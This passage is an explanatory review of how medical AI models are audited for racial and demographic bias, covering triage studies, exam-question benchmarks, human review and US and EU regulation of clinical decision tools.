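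Asking a model to reason step by step had different effects in the two studies. It reduced the differences between groups in Lee's study, but it raised the flip rates of four of the five models in EQUITRIAGE. The fifth, Gemini, put 93% of patients in level 1 when asked to reason this way. That looks more like a technical fault than a clinical judgement. The software may have picked up a number from the reasoning instead of the final answer, which would be worth checking.

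Hospitals that want to keep records on their own computers may prefer open models, which anyone can download and run. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them on 352 visits to a children's emergency department. The researchers ran each case without any background, then ran it again with a single line added about the child's race, language, housing or another circumstance. The prompt told the models to ignore such details unless they changed the clinical urgency. The researchers ran the original cases five times and dropped one model because it gave the same triage level in all five runs for only 3.7% of the children.

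These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, a small general model:

| Line added to the case | Rated less urgent | Rated more urgent |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% |
| Speaks English | 14.2% | 4.8% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% |
| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% |

Describing a child as Black changed 19.0% of the model's answers, and describing a child as White changed 15.9%. The net downward shift was nearly the same for both groups, at 2.0 percentage points for Black children and 1.7 for White children. The model mostly reacted to the presence of an extra line, and an audit designed like the ChatGPT Health study could have mistaken that reaction for racial bias. Language and housing had much larger effects, and in both cases the model rated the disadvantaged child as more urgent.

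Aljohani's team also trained a version of this model on about 117,000 case summaries with the triage levels nurses had assigned. Lines about race or language changed 4.6% of its answers, down from 19.2%. To check that the model had not simply learned to ignore added lines, the researchers added clinical facts that should matter. When the line said the child was having a seizure, the model raised the urgency in every case. Any audit that reports a low flip rate should include a positive control like this.

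A model that passes both tests could still have learned a bias from the nurses. If nurses underrated children whose notes mention an interpreter or a distant clinic, the model could learn to do the same. Adding the word "Black" to another child's note would not reveal this bias, because it leaves those details unchanged.

### What happened to the patients later

Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern, a medical centre in Dallas, tested AI triage on emergency records from Stanford and Beth Israel. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they paired patients who looked equally ill on arrival, though only one later got worse. They asked models which patient to see first, then changed a single detail and asked again, for 221,556 tests in all. The study, which Young and Matthews cite in their pain audit, used the patients' later outcomes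 to judge whether a changed answer was harmful.

Suppose a model ranks a patient who will get worse ahead of another patient, but reverses the order when the first patient's record mentions schizophrenia. This change is harmful because the sicker patient now waits longer. An ordinary paired test would count it as one flip without showing whether it hurt anyone.

Jarrett's team found harmful changes when the added detail was a psychiatric history, frequent emergency visits, homelessness, age or substance use, but not when it was race, language or insurance. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) compares the results to the stigmas that affect human triage. The finding on race is encouraging because these were borderline cases, though how encouraging depends on how small a racial effect the tests could detect.

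Homelessness lowered patients' priority here, although Aljohani's model and those in the Mount Sinai preprint rated homeless patients as more urgent. The format may explain the difference. A model that rates one patient at a time can give a high rating without lowering anyone else's priority, but a model that chooses between two patients has to rank one below the other. Nobody seems to have tested the same models on the same patients in both formats, which would show whether the format is responsible.

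A model can also disadvantage Black patients through these other details. Schizophrenia diagnoses are more common among Black Americans, so a model that moves patients with that diagnosis down the queue will move Black patients down more often, even if changing only the race in a patient's record has no effect. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (Zhang, 2026) tested 32 such indirect details on emergency records, each in a positive and a negative form, and found that they can change triage even when the record has no explicit label.

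### Stigmatising language in notes

The sceptical notes that swayed models in the study by Huang's team were invented, so they couldn't show how often such language appears in practice.

*Identifying Patterns of Stigmatizing Language Use in the Safety Net* searched 15 million notes on 851,130 patients from July 2022 to June 2023 for stigmatising terms. The safety net consists of hospitals and clinics that treat people whether or not they can pay. The terms appeared in 0.6% of all notes and 0.9% of emergency notes. But 3.1% of patients had at least one such note, which is the more relevant figure for a model that reads a patient's whole chart. The share was 15.9% for homeless patients and 15.3% for patients with a drug or alcohol disorder.

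After the researchers adjusted for other differences between patients, the factors most strongly associated with stigmatising language in a patient's notes were having two or more chronic conditions, a drug or alcohol disorder, Medicare insurance and homelessness. Race was not among them. Black patients may still be more exposed to such language, because adjusting for homelessness or addiction removes any racial gap that arises through them. Patients with chronic conditions also have more notes, so there are more chances for a stigmatising word to appear.

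The true figures are probably higher, because a search for listed words misses doubt that doctors express in other ways. A list might include "drug-seeking" but not "he was laughing with his brother until I came in". *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning*, which used keywords to select sentences from Beth Israel's emergency notes, acknowledges that this approach doesn't fully capture tone and phrasing. Searches can also flag harmless uses of a word. *Identifying stigmatizing language in clinical documentation*, a review of this research, found only one study that had evaluated how well its software worked.

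The triage audits mostly left such language out. EQUITRIAGE gave the models only a short complaint, vital signs, medicines and similar fields, with no doctors' notes. Using real patients made its cases more medically realistic, but it didn't test one of the main ways real records differ by race. A hospital could test this by running a model on its own notes, having clinicians reword the stigmatising sentences neutrally without changing the facts, and running the model again. If the rewording changed the model's output more for Black patients than for White patients, the hospital would know that wording contributes to a racial gap.

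### Who was really urgent

To calculate sensitivity or under-triage, researchers need a reference standard for which patients were urgent. Hospital databases record the triage level a nurse assigned to nearly every patient, which can serve as that standard. The nurse also had information the model lacks, such as how hard the patient was breathing and whether they could walk.

But the triage levels nurses assign can be biased. Young and Matthews cite a study of matched cases in which African American patients received less urgent ratings than White patients and waited longer. Suppose that 100 Black patients are critically ill and nurses rate 80 of them as urgent. A model that copies the nurses will get a perfect score when researchers grade it against the nurses' ratings, even though it misses 20 critically ill patients. A better model that catches 95 will appear to overrate the urgency of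 15.

The same problem affects attempts to improve a model. When Lee and colleagues showed GPT-4o 40 similar past patients with the urgency levels nurses had given them, its agreement with nurses on new patients rose from 57% to 68%. The share of all patients it rated as less urgent than the nurse did fell from 31.8% to 14.3%. This is a large improvement if the nurses were right, but the model would also learn any bias the nurses had from these examples. Researchers can use this kind of learning to study bias in past decisions. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) uses a model trained on past triage decisions to look for sex bias in them.

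Diagnoses in the chart are no safer, because a disease that nobody looked for isn't there. The main alternatives each have a different weakness:

| Reference standard | Advantage | What it misses or distorts |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's triage level | Available for nearly every patient | Repeats any bias in the nurse's judgement |
| Hospital admission | Common enough to compare groups | Misses ill patients wrongly sent home, and counts some admitted because they had nowhere safe to go |
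| Intensive care | Closer to severe illness | Misses emergencies that quick treatment resolved, and depends on doctors' decisions and free beds |
| Death | Depends least on anyone's opinion | Rare, misses patients whom treatment saved, and reflects later care as well as illness |
| Expert panel | Can judge what the patient needed on arrival | Expensive, and usually relies on the same incomplete notes |

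Outcomes alone aren't enough to judge a triage decision. A patient with a severe allergic reaction may need adrenaline within minutes but go home a few hours later. That patient wouldn't count as seriously ill by any outcome in the table, so a model that sent them to the back of the queue would be scored as correct.

Admission is an imperfect measure of illness, much as cost was in the 2019 care algorithm. If doctors admit Black patients less readily than White patients with the same illness, a fair model will seem to exaggerate how ill the Black patients are. The calibration check in EQUITRIAGE counted a patient as seriously ill if the visit ended in admission, transfer or death, so it would have missed any bias against women that DeepSeek shared with the doctors who decided on admission.

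An expert panel can avoid some of this by reading the notes with the patient's race removed, though the wording of the notes may still influence the panel. Lee's study included a Korean set of 580 test patients whose triage levels experts had agreed on afterwards, and the researchers consider those levels more reliable than the ones the Boston nurses assigned. But they tested the effect of race only on the Boston sample.

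Few studies have compared patient groups by any of these outcomes. In *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology, mostly tools other than language models. In four studies of critical care or deterioration, the tools gave a randomly chosen patient who had such an outcome a higher risk score than one who did not about 87% of the time. The review's findings on equity were projections based on assumptions, not observed results. Ashour and El-Banna call for calibration checks by subgroup and equity audits before hospitals adopt these tools routinely.

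It is probably best to use several standards and have a panel review the patients for whom they give different results. If a model misses more Black patients than White ones whether it is judged against intensive care admission, death or the panel's opinion, a flaw in any one standard is unlikely to explain the difference.

Severe outcomes are rare, so testing whether a model misses them more often in one racial group takes many records. Suppose a hospital has 50,000 emergency visits a year, a fifth of them by Black patients, and 1% of patients need intensive care. That makes 100 critically ill Black patients. If a model catches 90 of them, its true sensitivity for Black patients could plausibly be from about 83% to 94%. A five-percentage-point gap in sensitivity between Black and White patients could easily go undetected for a year, so hospitals would need to combine their records to find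 it sooner.

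## Question sets and expert review before release

Patient records and later outcomes take time to collect, so the quickest way to check a new model is to give it ready-made questions. Researchers can change the patient's race in exam questions and have a computer mark the answers, or have people read the model's open-ended answers and judge them for bias.

### Exam questions with a detail changed

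Most of the exam tests start from MedQA, a public set of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. Because each question has a known answer, researchers can measure accuracy for each group as well as the flip rate.

*Auditing Demographic Bias in Mistral* (Ahmed and Sadka) used fixed rules to change only the patient's sex, race or age, producing a set of 4,659 items called MedQA-Demog. Mistral 7B, a small open model, showed accuracy gaps of less than four percentage points on this set, none of them statistically significant. But the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 5.7 points or more, so it can't rule out a four-point gap. Simple demographic changes also produced small gaps in larger models. *How Can We Diagnose and Treat Bias in Large Language Models* (Benkirane, Kay and Perez-Ortiz, 2024) used difficult cases from a medical journal. Adding "Black" to the cases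 lowered GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy by 1.9 points, and adding "White" lowered it by 0.9.

A badly made swap can change answers for reasons that have little to do with race. In *Beyond Accuracy*, the study mentioned earlier in which 20.3% of answers changed, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) put six descriptions of race and sex in front of 150 MedQA questions and gave them to six models. The software made the patient 45 unless the question already opened with the patient's age. As a result, the first sentence of one question described the patient as both a 45-year-old White man and a 25-year-old woman. Another question asked about the statistics of a study and had no patient.

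Purkayastha and colleagues ran each original question ten times but don't report how often the answers differed, so readers can't compare the 20.3% with the variation between identical runs. The 20.3% also doesn't match the rates for individual models, which range from 16.0% to 59.3% and average 36%. Every model faced the same number of comparisons, so the average should be 20.3%. GPT-4o mini, which the study used to look for stereotypes in the explanations, flagged 3,128 of 5,400, but no clinician checked the results.

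Rezaei and Shakeri (2026), in *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, used a better control. They expanded 150 MedQA questions into 1,650 versions by naming the patient's cultural group, adding a cultural detail such as evening prayer at a mosque, or doing both. The groups were Indigenous Canadians, Middle Eastern Muslims and Southeast Asians, so the results don't cover Black patients. A neutral version added only that the patient came with a relative and showed ID. These are the accuracies when the models answered with just a letter, averaged over the three groups:

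| Version | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Neutral sentence added | 90.7% | 94.0% |
| Group named | 90.4% | 93.8% |
| Cultural detail added | 90.7% | 93.6% |
| Group named and detail added | 86.4% | 86.9% |

Naming the group made almost no difference compared with the neutral sentence, but naming it along with a cultural detail lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points. Part of that drop may have come from details that were medically relevant. In one case, a man's chest pain began in a bar in the original version and after a heavy meal at a religious gathering in a Muslim version. A clinician confirmed that the right answer stayed the same in every version, but a heavy meal suggests indigestion and could make the question harder whatever the patient's group.

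The neutral control also needs checking. When the models had to explain their answers, adding the neutral sentence changed none of the answers from four of the five models. One of those four, Llama 3.1 8B, changed 20% to 33% of its answers when the added text was cultural. When it answered with only a letter, the same neutral sentence lowered its accuracy by four points. It is therefore surprising that none of its answers changed when it had to explain them, and someone should check that the original answers weren't counted twice.

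### Wording written to cause errors

FairMedQA produces much larger gaps. According to the *Replication Package for Creating the FairMedQA Benchmark* (2026), it has 801 MedQA vignettes, each with a neutral version and six others that describe the patient as Black, White, female, male, low-income or high-income. Pairing each of the six with the neutral version gives 4,806 pairs. Across twelve models, accuracy differed between groups by 3 to 19 percentage points.

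The wording comes from several language models working in sequence:

1. One model removes details such as sex from the original question.
2. Another model writes three sentences about the patient's background. Its instructions are to make a right answer more likely ("favorable") or a wrong one more likely ("unfavorable"). It can see the correct answer and may hint at a wrong diagnosis, but it must not change the medical facts.
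3. A third model works the sentences into the case.
4. GPT-4o mini answers the new question. If the background hasn't had the intended effect, the writer gets feedback and tries again, for up to three rounds.
5. People review the finished versions.

In one example question, about how a chemotherapy drug fights cancer, a man with bladder cancer has ringing in his ear after treatment. In one version, he is White and affluent, was treated at a nationally recognised cancer centre and understands his treatment plan. In the other, he is Black and bisexual, has a low income, went to a community clinic and is confused about his treatment. GPT-4o answered the first version correctly and the second incorrectly.

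Much more than race changed in the example, so it doesn't show that race caused the error. The Black patient's insurance also ruled out some standard treatments, which makes it less certain which drug he received. GPT-4o still identified the likely drug, cisplatin, but explained how it damages hearing instead of how it treats cancer. To isolate race, the researchers could give each background to patients of both races, so that a Black patient also attends the famous cancer centre and a White patient also attends the community clinic.

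The size of the gaps also depends on how many attempts the writer makes. In an early version of the set, 13.3% of the Black versions had the intended effect in the first round, and two more rounds raised the total to about 30%. The total rose because the writer had more chances to find wording that misled GPT-4o mini, not because the model's answers to Black patients had become worse. Some of the writer's successes may also have been random variation.

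FairMedQA's gaps therefore don't estimate error rates in ordinary use. Suppose misleading background causes an extra error in 15 of every 100 cases that contain it, but only 1 in 100 real notes contains anything like it. It would then cause about 15 extra errors in 10,000 notes. FairMedQA can help estimate how often such background causes errors, but not how often it appears in real notes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's safety report on that model, similarly warns that error rates on some of its safety tests don't represent average use because OpenAI deliberately chose difficult prompts.

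Provoked errors are still worth finding because they show developers which wording to investigate, and even highly accurate models can make them. Vals AI's *MedQA*, an independent test, added racial stereotypes to exam questions, such as a Black patient whom staff perceive as hostile. OpenAI's o1 had the highest accuracy of the models listed, at 96.5%, but was one of two models that did significantly worse with the stereotypes for every racial group, including White patients. The stereotypes differed by group, so a larger drop for one group might only mean that its stereotypes were more distracting.

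### When the questions are public

Vals AI stopped running its test on new models in April 2026 because scores had become too high to tell the models apart. It also warns that models may have seen the original questions in training, because MedQA has been public since 2020. This contamination can hide bias as well as raise accuracy.

Suppose that, on new questions, a model is right for 85% of White patients and 75% of Black patients. If it has memorised the answers to 60% of a test's questions, it will get those right whatever the patient's race. Its measured accuracy will be 94% for White patients and 90% for Black patients, so the gap will appear to be four points instead of ten. FairMedQA's altered questions and their correct answers are free to download, so future models may memorise those too. An auditor can check for memorisation by writing new questions, keeping them private and comparing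 the gap on them with the gap on the public questions.

If a model shows only a small gap on new questions where only the patient's stated race is changed, and the test was large enough to rule out a bigger gap, a hospital can reasonably conclude that stating a patient's race rarely changes which option the model picks in textbook cases. That conclusion applies only to the configuration and groups tested. It doesn't extend to patients who write in dialect, records with missing diagnoses, or the stereotyped patients a model may invent when writing practice cases. Multiple-choice questions also don't test what a model would tell a patient in a free-text answer.

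### People judging open answers

*A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases* (Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google researchers had people read and rate full answers from the company's medical model, Med-PaLM 2. The researchers built EquityMedQA, seven sets with 4,619 questions or pairs of questions in total, most of them designed to draw out bias. Some questions contain a prejudiced assumption, some ask about health gaps in the United States, and others concern tropical diseases. The study collected 17,099 ratings.

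Raters used one form to judge a single answer, a second to compare two answers to the same question, and a third to review answers to two questions that differed in the patient's identity or circumstances. On the third form, they also judged whether the ideal answers should differ, which can't be determined from paired prompts alone.

All three forms listed six kinds of bias:

- inaccuracy for some groups
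- leaving out some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- ignoring social causes of unequal health
- accepting a prejudiced assumption in the question
- withholding information or resources from some groups

Health equity experts found bias in 12.6% of the answers to EquityMedQA and 3.0% of the answers to ordinary health questions. The higher figure, like FairMedQA's gaps, comes from questions chosen to elicit biased answers. Physicians flagged a similar share of EquityMedQA answers (14.1%), but the two groups often disagreed about which answers were biased. On a mixture of ordinary and adversarial questions, equity experts flagged 22.0% of the answers and physicians flagged 7.8%.

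| Raters | What they caught |
|---|---|
| Physicians | More bias than equity experts in answers to ordinary health questions and to adversarial questions written by a model |
| Health equity experts | More inaccuracy and missing perspectives in answers about US health gaps |
| Consumers | More bias overall than either expert group on the mixed set, with younger raters especially likely to flag stereotypes and missing social causes |

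Black consumers also reported bias significantly more often than White consumers. They may have noticed faults others missed, or applied a stricter standard. Without a reference standard for bias, we can't tell from the ratings which group was right. Agreement was also weak within each group, so a developer who hired a different set of five physicians might get a different result.

The raters missed some plain errors. Pfohl and colleagues also gave Med-PaLM 2 the nine questions that Omiye's team had used to test chatbots for debunked racial claims. One answer repeated the false claim about skin thickness, but only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts flagged it. Most raters also accepted answers that recommended the abandoned kidney formula. A physician who learned that formula in training may not notice anything wrong, and an expert in the social causes of illness may never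 have calculated an eGFR.

How a developer combines the ratings therefore affects how many errors the review catches. Suppose each rater has a 20% chance of noticing an error, independently of the others. At least one of five raters will notice it 67% of the time, but a majority will do so only 6% of the time. Counting every flag catches more errors but also produces more false alarms to review. For known errors such as the kidney formula, a written checklist would be cheaper and more reliable than relying on raters to notice them.

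Human review can reveal faults that multiple-choice tests can't, such as an answer that blames patients for late cancer diagnoses without mentioning poor access to screening. But it is slow, and this study covered only one fixed answer per question from Google's own models, which are now old. Reviews also need human answers for comparison. When raters compared Med-PaLM 2's answers to ordinary health questions with physicians' answers and judged one more biased, it was more often the physician's.

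### Reducing the gaps by prompting

If a test finds a gap, the easiest remedy is to change the model's instructions. Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology*. They took 286 published radiology cases and wrote eight versions of each, one for every combination of four racial groups and two sexes. The models read either a description of the scans or the images themselves. The prompt was a basic request for a diagnosis, a request to repeat the diagnosis ten times and reconcile the results, or a request to think step by step.

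| Prompt | Comparisons by race or sex | Significant differences | Expected by chance if there were no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 96 | 10 | about 5 |
| Repeat and reconcile | 96 | 4 | about 5 |
| Step by step | 96 | 0 | about 5 |

Horiuchi and colleagues found 14 significant differences in 288 comparisons, almost exactly the number expected by chance, and did not correct for multiple comparisons. This is weak evidence for their conclusions that the models were biased and that step-by-step prompting may help.

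The drop from ten significant results to zero doesn't measure how much the gaps changed in size. When GPT-5 read images, its accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower for Black men than for White men with the basic prompt, and 2.1 points lower with the step-by-step prompt. Neither gap was significant. To show that a prompt reduces bias, researchers would have to test whether the gaps shrink. The cases were also online before the models' training data ended, so memorised answers may have hidden some of the bias.

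Other results are mixed. In the test of cultural details, asking for a short explanation reduced GPT-5.2's loss of accuracy from 6.2 to 2.7 points when both cues were present, but increased the loss for a small medical model, MedGemma 4B, from 3.7 to 4.5. Step-by-step reasoning narrowed the differences between groups in one of the emergency triage studies but raised most models' flip rates in the other. Benkirane and colleagues told models to be fair, but found that prompting alone was not enough and that further training could reduce gender bias but introduce ethnic bias. A developer who fixes one gap therefore has to retest every group and check that the model still responds to race when it is medically relevant.

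### What developers measure

OpenAI tests its models on HealthBench and HealthBench Professional, two sets of realistic health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, they assess accuracy, safety, communication, awareness of context, completeness and whether the model sends people to a doctor when it should. None of these measures differences between racial groups, so a model could improve on all six and still give Black patients worse advice.

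OpenAI could use the same conversations to look for a racial gap. It would need to write versions that differ only in the patient's race or a cue to it, run each version several times, and report scores separately for each group. The physicians' criteria would serve as the reference standard.

Anyone publishing such results would also have to state the exact configuration tested. OpenAI published its report on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and revised the model's HealthBench scores on 22 September because it had run the test with the wrong configuration.

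## What US and European rules require

OpenAI decides what its health tests measure, but the law can require more of a developer or a hospital, depending on the product. If a tool uses a language model to read a patient's notes and show the doctor a ranked list of possible diagnoses, the main duty to check it for racial bias falls on the hospital in the United States. In the European Union, the developer will bear most of that duty from 2028. None of the rules sets a maximum flip rate or subgroup performance gap.

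### The hospital's duty in the United States

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money, as nearly all hospitals do. In 2024, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule that applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The rule's text, in eCFR's *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (2024), uses this term for anything a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, automated or not. This includes both language models and kidney formulas on printed cards. Software for billing, scheduling or staffing is excluded if it has no bearing on clinical decisions, according to National Law Review.

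The rule, 45 CFR 92.210, has three parts:

- A hospital must not discriminate through its use of these tools.
- It must make continuing "reasonable efforts" to identify tools with inputs that measure race or another protected trait.
- For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The ban took effect in July 2024, and hospitals had until 1 May 2025 to comply with the other two parts.

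The rule doesn't require any particular test. In the explanation it published with the rule in the Federal Register (2024), HHS listed factors it may consider when judging a hospital's efforts, including the hospital's size and resources, what the developer told the hospital about possible discrimination, and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating its tools. A small clinic might satisfy the rule by reading the vendor's documents and telling its doctors about known problems, but a large teaching hospital would probably have to do more.

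The duty to identify tools is easier to apply to formulas than to language models. The old kidney formula had an input for race, so a hospital could find it by checking a list of inputs. The 2019 care algorithm had no such input, so on a plain reading a hospital would not have had to identify it or reduce its risks, even though it harmed Black patients. The diagnosis tool is harder to classify because it has no race field but reads notes that may describe "a Black woman". A cautious hospital would treat it as covered. Another might delete explicit demographic labels from the notes and argue that the duty no longer applies, even though indirect cues remain.

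Section 1557's general ban on discrimination applies whatever a tool's inputs are, but it's unclear whether it covers unintended bias. In July 2026, HHS ended disparate-impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, so organisations are no longer liable under Title VI for practices that unintentionally harm one racial group more than others. According to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026), the change is limited to Title VI. But Section 1557 takes its ban on racial discrimination, and the means of enforcing it, from Title VI, so a hospital could argue that unintended effects no longer violate Section 1557 either. HHS will still consider statistical disparities, along with other evidence, when it investigates whether discrimination was intentional.

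A federal judge in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule in October 2025 (HHS, 2026). Those parts concerned sex discrimination and gender identity. The list in the Federal Register (2026) doesn't include the provision on decision support tools, which was still in the federal code in July 2026. If HHS finds that a hospital has discriminated, it can order the hospital to correct the effects and can ultimately move to cut off federal funds.

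### What the vendor has to disclose

To judge a diagnosis tool, a hospital needs to know how the developer tested it. A federal rule called HTI-1 made some vendors disclose this. It came from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the part of HHS that certifies health-record software. From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool had to give users 31 facts about it, a list often called an AI model card. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), the facts covered who built and funded the tool, which patients it was for, what data it learned from, how it was validated, how well it performed and how it would be monitored. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

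HTI-1 made vendors disclose their test results but set no pass mark, so a vendor could comply even if its tool tested poorly. The rule applied only to tools supplied as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. A hospital that bought its diagnosis tool separately from a start-up might never have received a model card.

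ONC has finalized the removal of the model card requirement, which it proposed in December 2025 as part of the HTI-5 rule. The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, removes 14 of the 60 certification criteria, whereas the proposal would have removed 34, Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. It still removes the model cards, according to Pennic (2026) in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 60 days after publication, 27 December 2026, with a few changes following on 1 January. In early December, the disclosure requirement is therefore still formally in force, but it will end within weeks.

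After that, the hospital will still have to make reasonable efforts, but the vendor won't have to supply the information the hospital needs. The hospital can instead use the contract to demand information such as error rates by race, the number of patients behind each figure, the exact configuration tested and notice of any change to the model. A large hospital chain can probably insist on these terms, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the vendor offers.

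### When the tool counts as a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. In 2016, Congress exempted decision support software that meets four conditions, which the FDA interprets in its *Clinical Decision Support Software* guidance (2026):

| Condition for exemption | Does the diagnosis tool meet it? |
|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images or signals | Yes, because it reads only text |
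| It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or guidelines | Yes |
| It supports or advises a health professional | Yes, as long as patients don't use it directly |
| The professional can independently review the basis for its advice and need not rely mainly on it | It depends on what the tool shows the doctor |

The last condition is hard for a language model to meet, because its written explanation may not match the calculation behind its answer. The tool could instead show the doctor the relevant passages in the notes and a guideline that supports each diagnosis, so the doctor could check whether a diagnosis is reasonable. But the doctor couldn't tell from this whether the tool would have ranked the diagnoses differently for a White patient with the same notes, so a tool could qualify for the exemption and still be biased.

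In January 2026, the FDA relaxed its enforcement policy for some tools that recommend a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). Use in time-critical situations can still bring a product under FDA oversight, according to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* (2026). The same diagnosis tool might therefore be exempt in a clinic but count as a device in an emergency department.

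A developer can sell an exempt tool without showing the FDA any test results. If the tool is a device that needs FDA review, the developer has to provide evidence that it is safe and effective, and reviewers can ask for results by patient group.

### Colorado's shrinking law

State law could have filled some of these gaps. Colorado's 2024 AI law, the first of its kind in the country, would have required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination in important decisions, including health care decisions. It never took effect. According to Alston & Bird (2026), the AI company xAI sued in April 2026, mainly on free speech grounds, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case with an equal protection argument.

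In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, mandatory risk management programmes and annual impact assessments. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it also broadly exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including hospitals, except when they use AI for employment decisions. The new law therefore adds almost nothing to the hospital's duty to test the diagnosis tool.

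### Europe's stricter duties, postponed to 2028

Under EU law, software that suggests diagnoses to doctors is normally a medical device that an independent body must assess before it goes on sale. The EU's AI Act classes AI in such devices as high-risk. The Act, which Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with its latest changes, gives the developer of a high-risk system several duties that bear on racial bias:

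| Stage | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Data | Use training and test data that represent the intended patients well enough, examine the data for biases that could harm health or lead to discrimination, and take steps to correct them |
| Testing | Test the system before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance |
| Documentation | Record the test results and tell the hospital how accurate the system is, including for specific groups where appropriate |
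| Monitoring | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use |

The hospital has to follow the developer's instructions, monitor the tool and make sure any input data it controls suits the tool's purpose. The body that assesses the device under medical-device law also checks it against the AI Act's requirements, so the developer doesn't need two approvals.

Setting thresholds in advance, as in an equivalence test, is good practice. But the developer chooses them, so it could set a demanding threshold for overall accuracy and a lenient one for the gap between groups. Whether the rules prevent this will depend largely on the technical standards for meeting these duties and on how firmly assessors question a developer's choices.

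These duties don't apply yet because an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them when it came into force in July 2026. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices and other regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the necessary standards and guidelines first, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026).

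The Act also exempts tools that go on sale before the start date from the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly. In 2029, a hospital could therefore still be using a diagnosis tool that nobody has examined for bias under the Act. How long a tool stays exempt will depend partly on whether replacing its underlying language model counts as a significant change, as it surely should.

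Until then, medical-device law applies by itself. It requires clinical evidence that the tool works for its intended patients, and monitoring after it is sold, but it doesn't specifically require results broken down by race.

A developer that wants to test for racial bias in Europe also needs to know the patients' ethnicity, which EU privacy law treats as sensitive data. The amendment widened the legal basis for using such data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). But if a hospital hasn't recorded its patients' ethnicity, the developer can't compare the tool's error rates between groups, though it can still run paired prompts.

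### The same symptoms typed into a chatbot

Suppose the patient skips the hospital and describes the same symptoms to a consumer chatbot at home. Few of these rules then apply:

| Rule | Chatbot used at home |
|---|---|
| Section 1557 | Doesn't apply unless the company receives federal health funding |
| HTI-1 disclosure | Doesn't apply, because the chatbot isn't part of certified record software |
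| FDA device rules | May apply, depending on what the company says the chatbot is for |
| Colorado's new law | Unlikely to apply, because advice to a user isn't a decision about access to care |
| EU high-risk duties | Don't apply unless the company intends the chatbot for a medical purpose |

Selling a chatbot to the government wouldn't bring a company under Section 1557, because the rule doesn't count ordinary purchases as financial assistance. But if a hospital offers the chatbot to patients as part of their care, or its doctors use it to help with diagnoses, the hospital's own duties under the rule could apply.

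The FDA's exemption for decision support covers only advice to health professionals. Decision support for patients is generally a device, according to CITI Program (2026), which trains researchers in compliance. But software is a device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, which the FDA judges largely from the product's functions and marketing. A company can therefore say, as OpenAI does, that its chatbot is not for diagnosis, even though many people use chatbots to work out what is wrong with them.

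Under EU law, too, the rules depend on the maker's intended purpose. The AI Act requires companies to tell users of general chatbots that they are talking to an AI, and it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks. Neither requirement obliges a company to check whether Black and White users with the same symptoms get equally good advice.

The law therefore offers the least protection to patients who use a tool at home, who are also the least likely to have someone check its answer. In a hospital, a doctor may notice when the tool leaves out an obvious diagnosis.

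### The dispute over lighter and stricter rules

ONC argues that removing requirements gives developers more time for what hospitals need and helps new companies compete, which gives hospitals more choice. It estimates that HTI-5 as a whole will save $1.55 billion. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility when it proposed dropping model cards. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) report in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA commissioner Marty Makary described the agency's January changes as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

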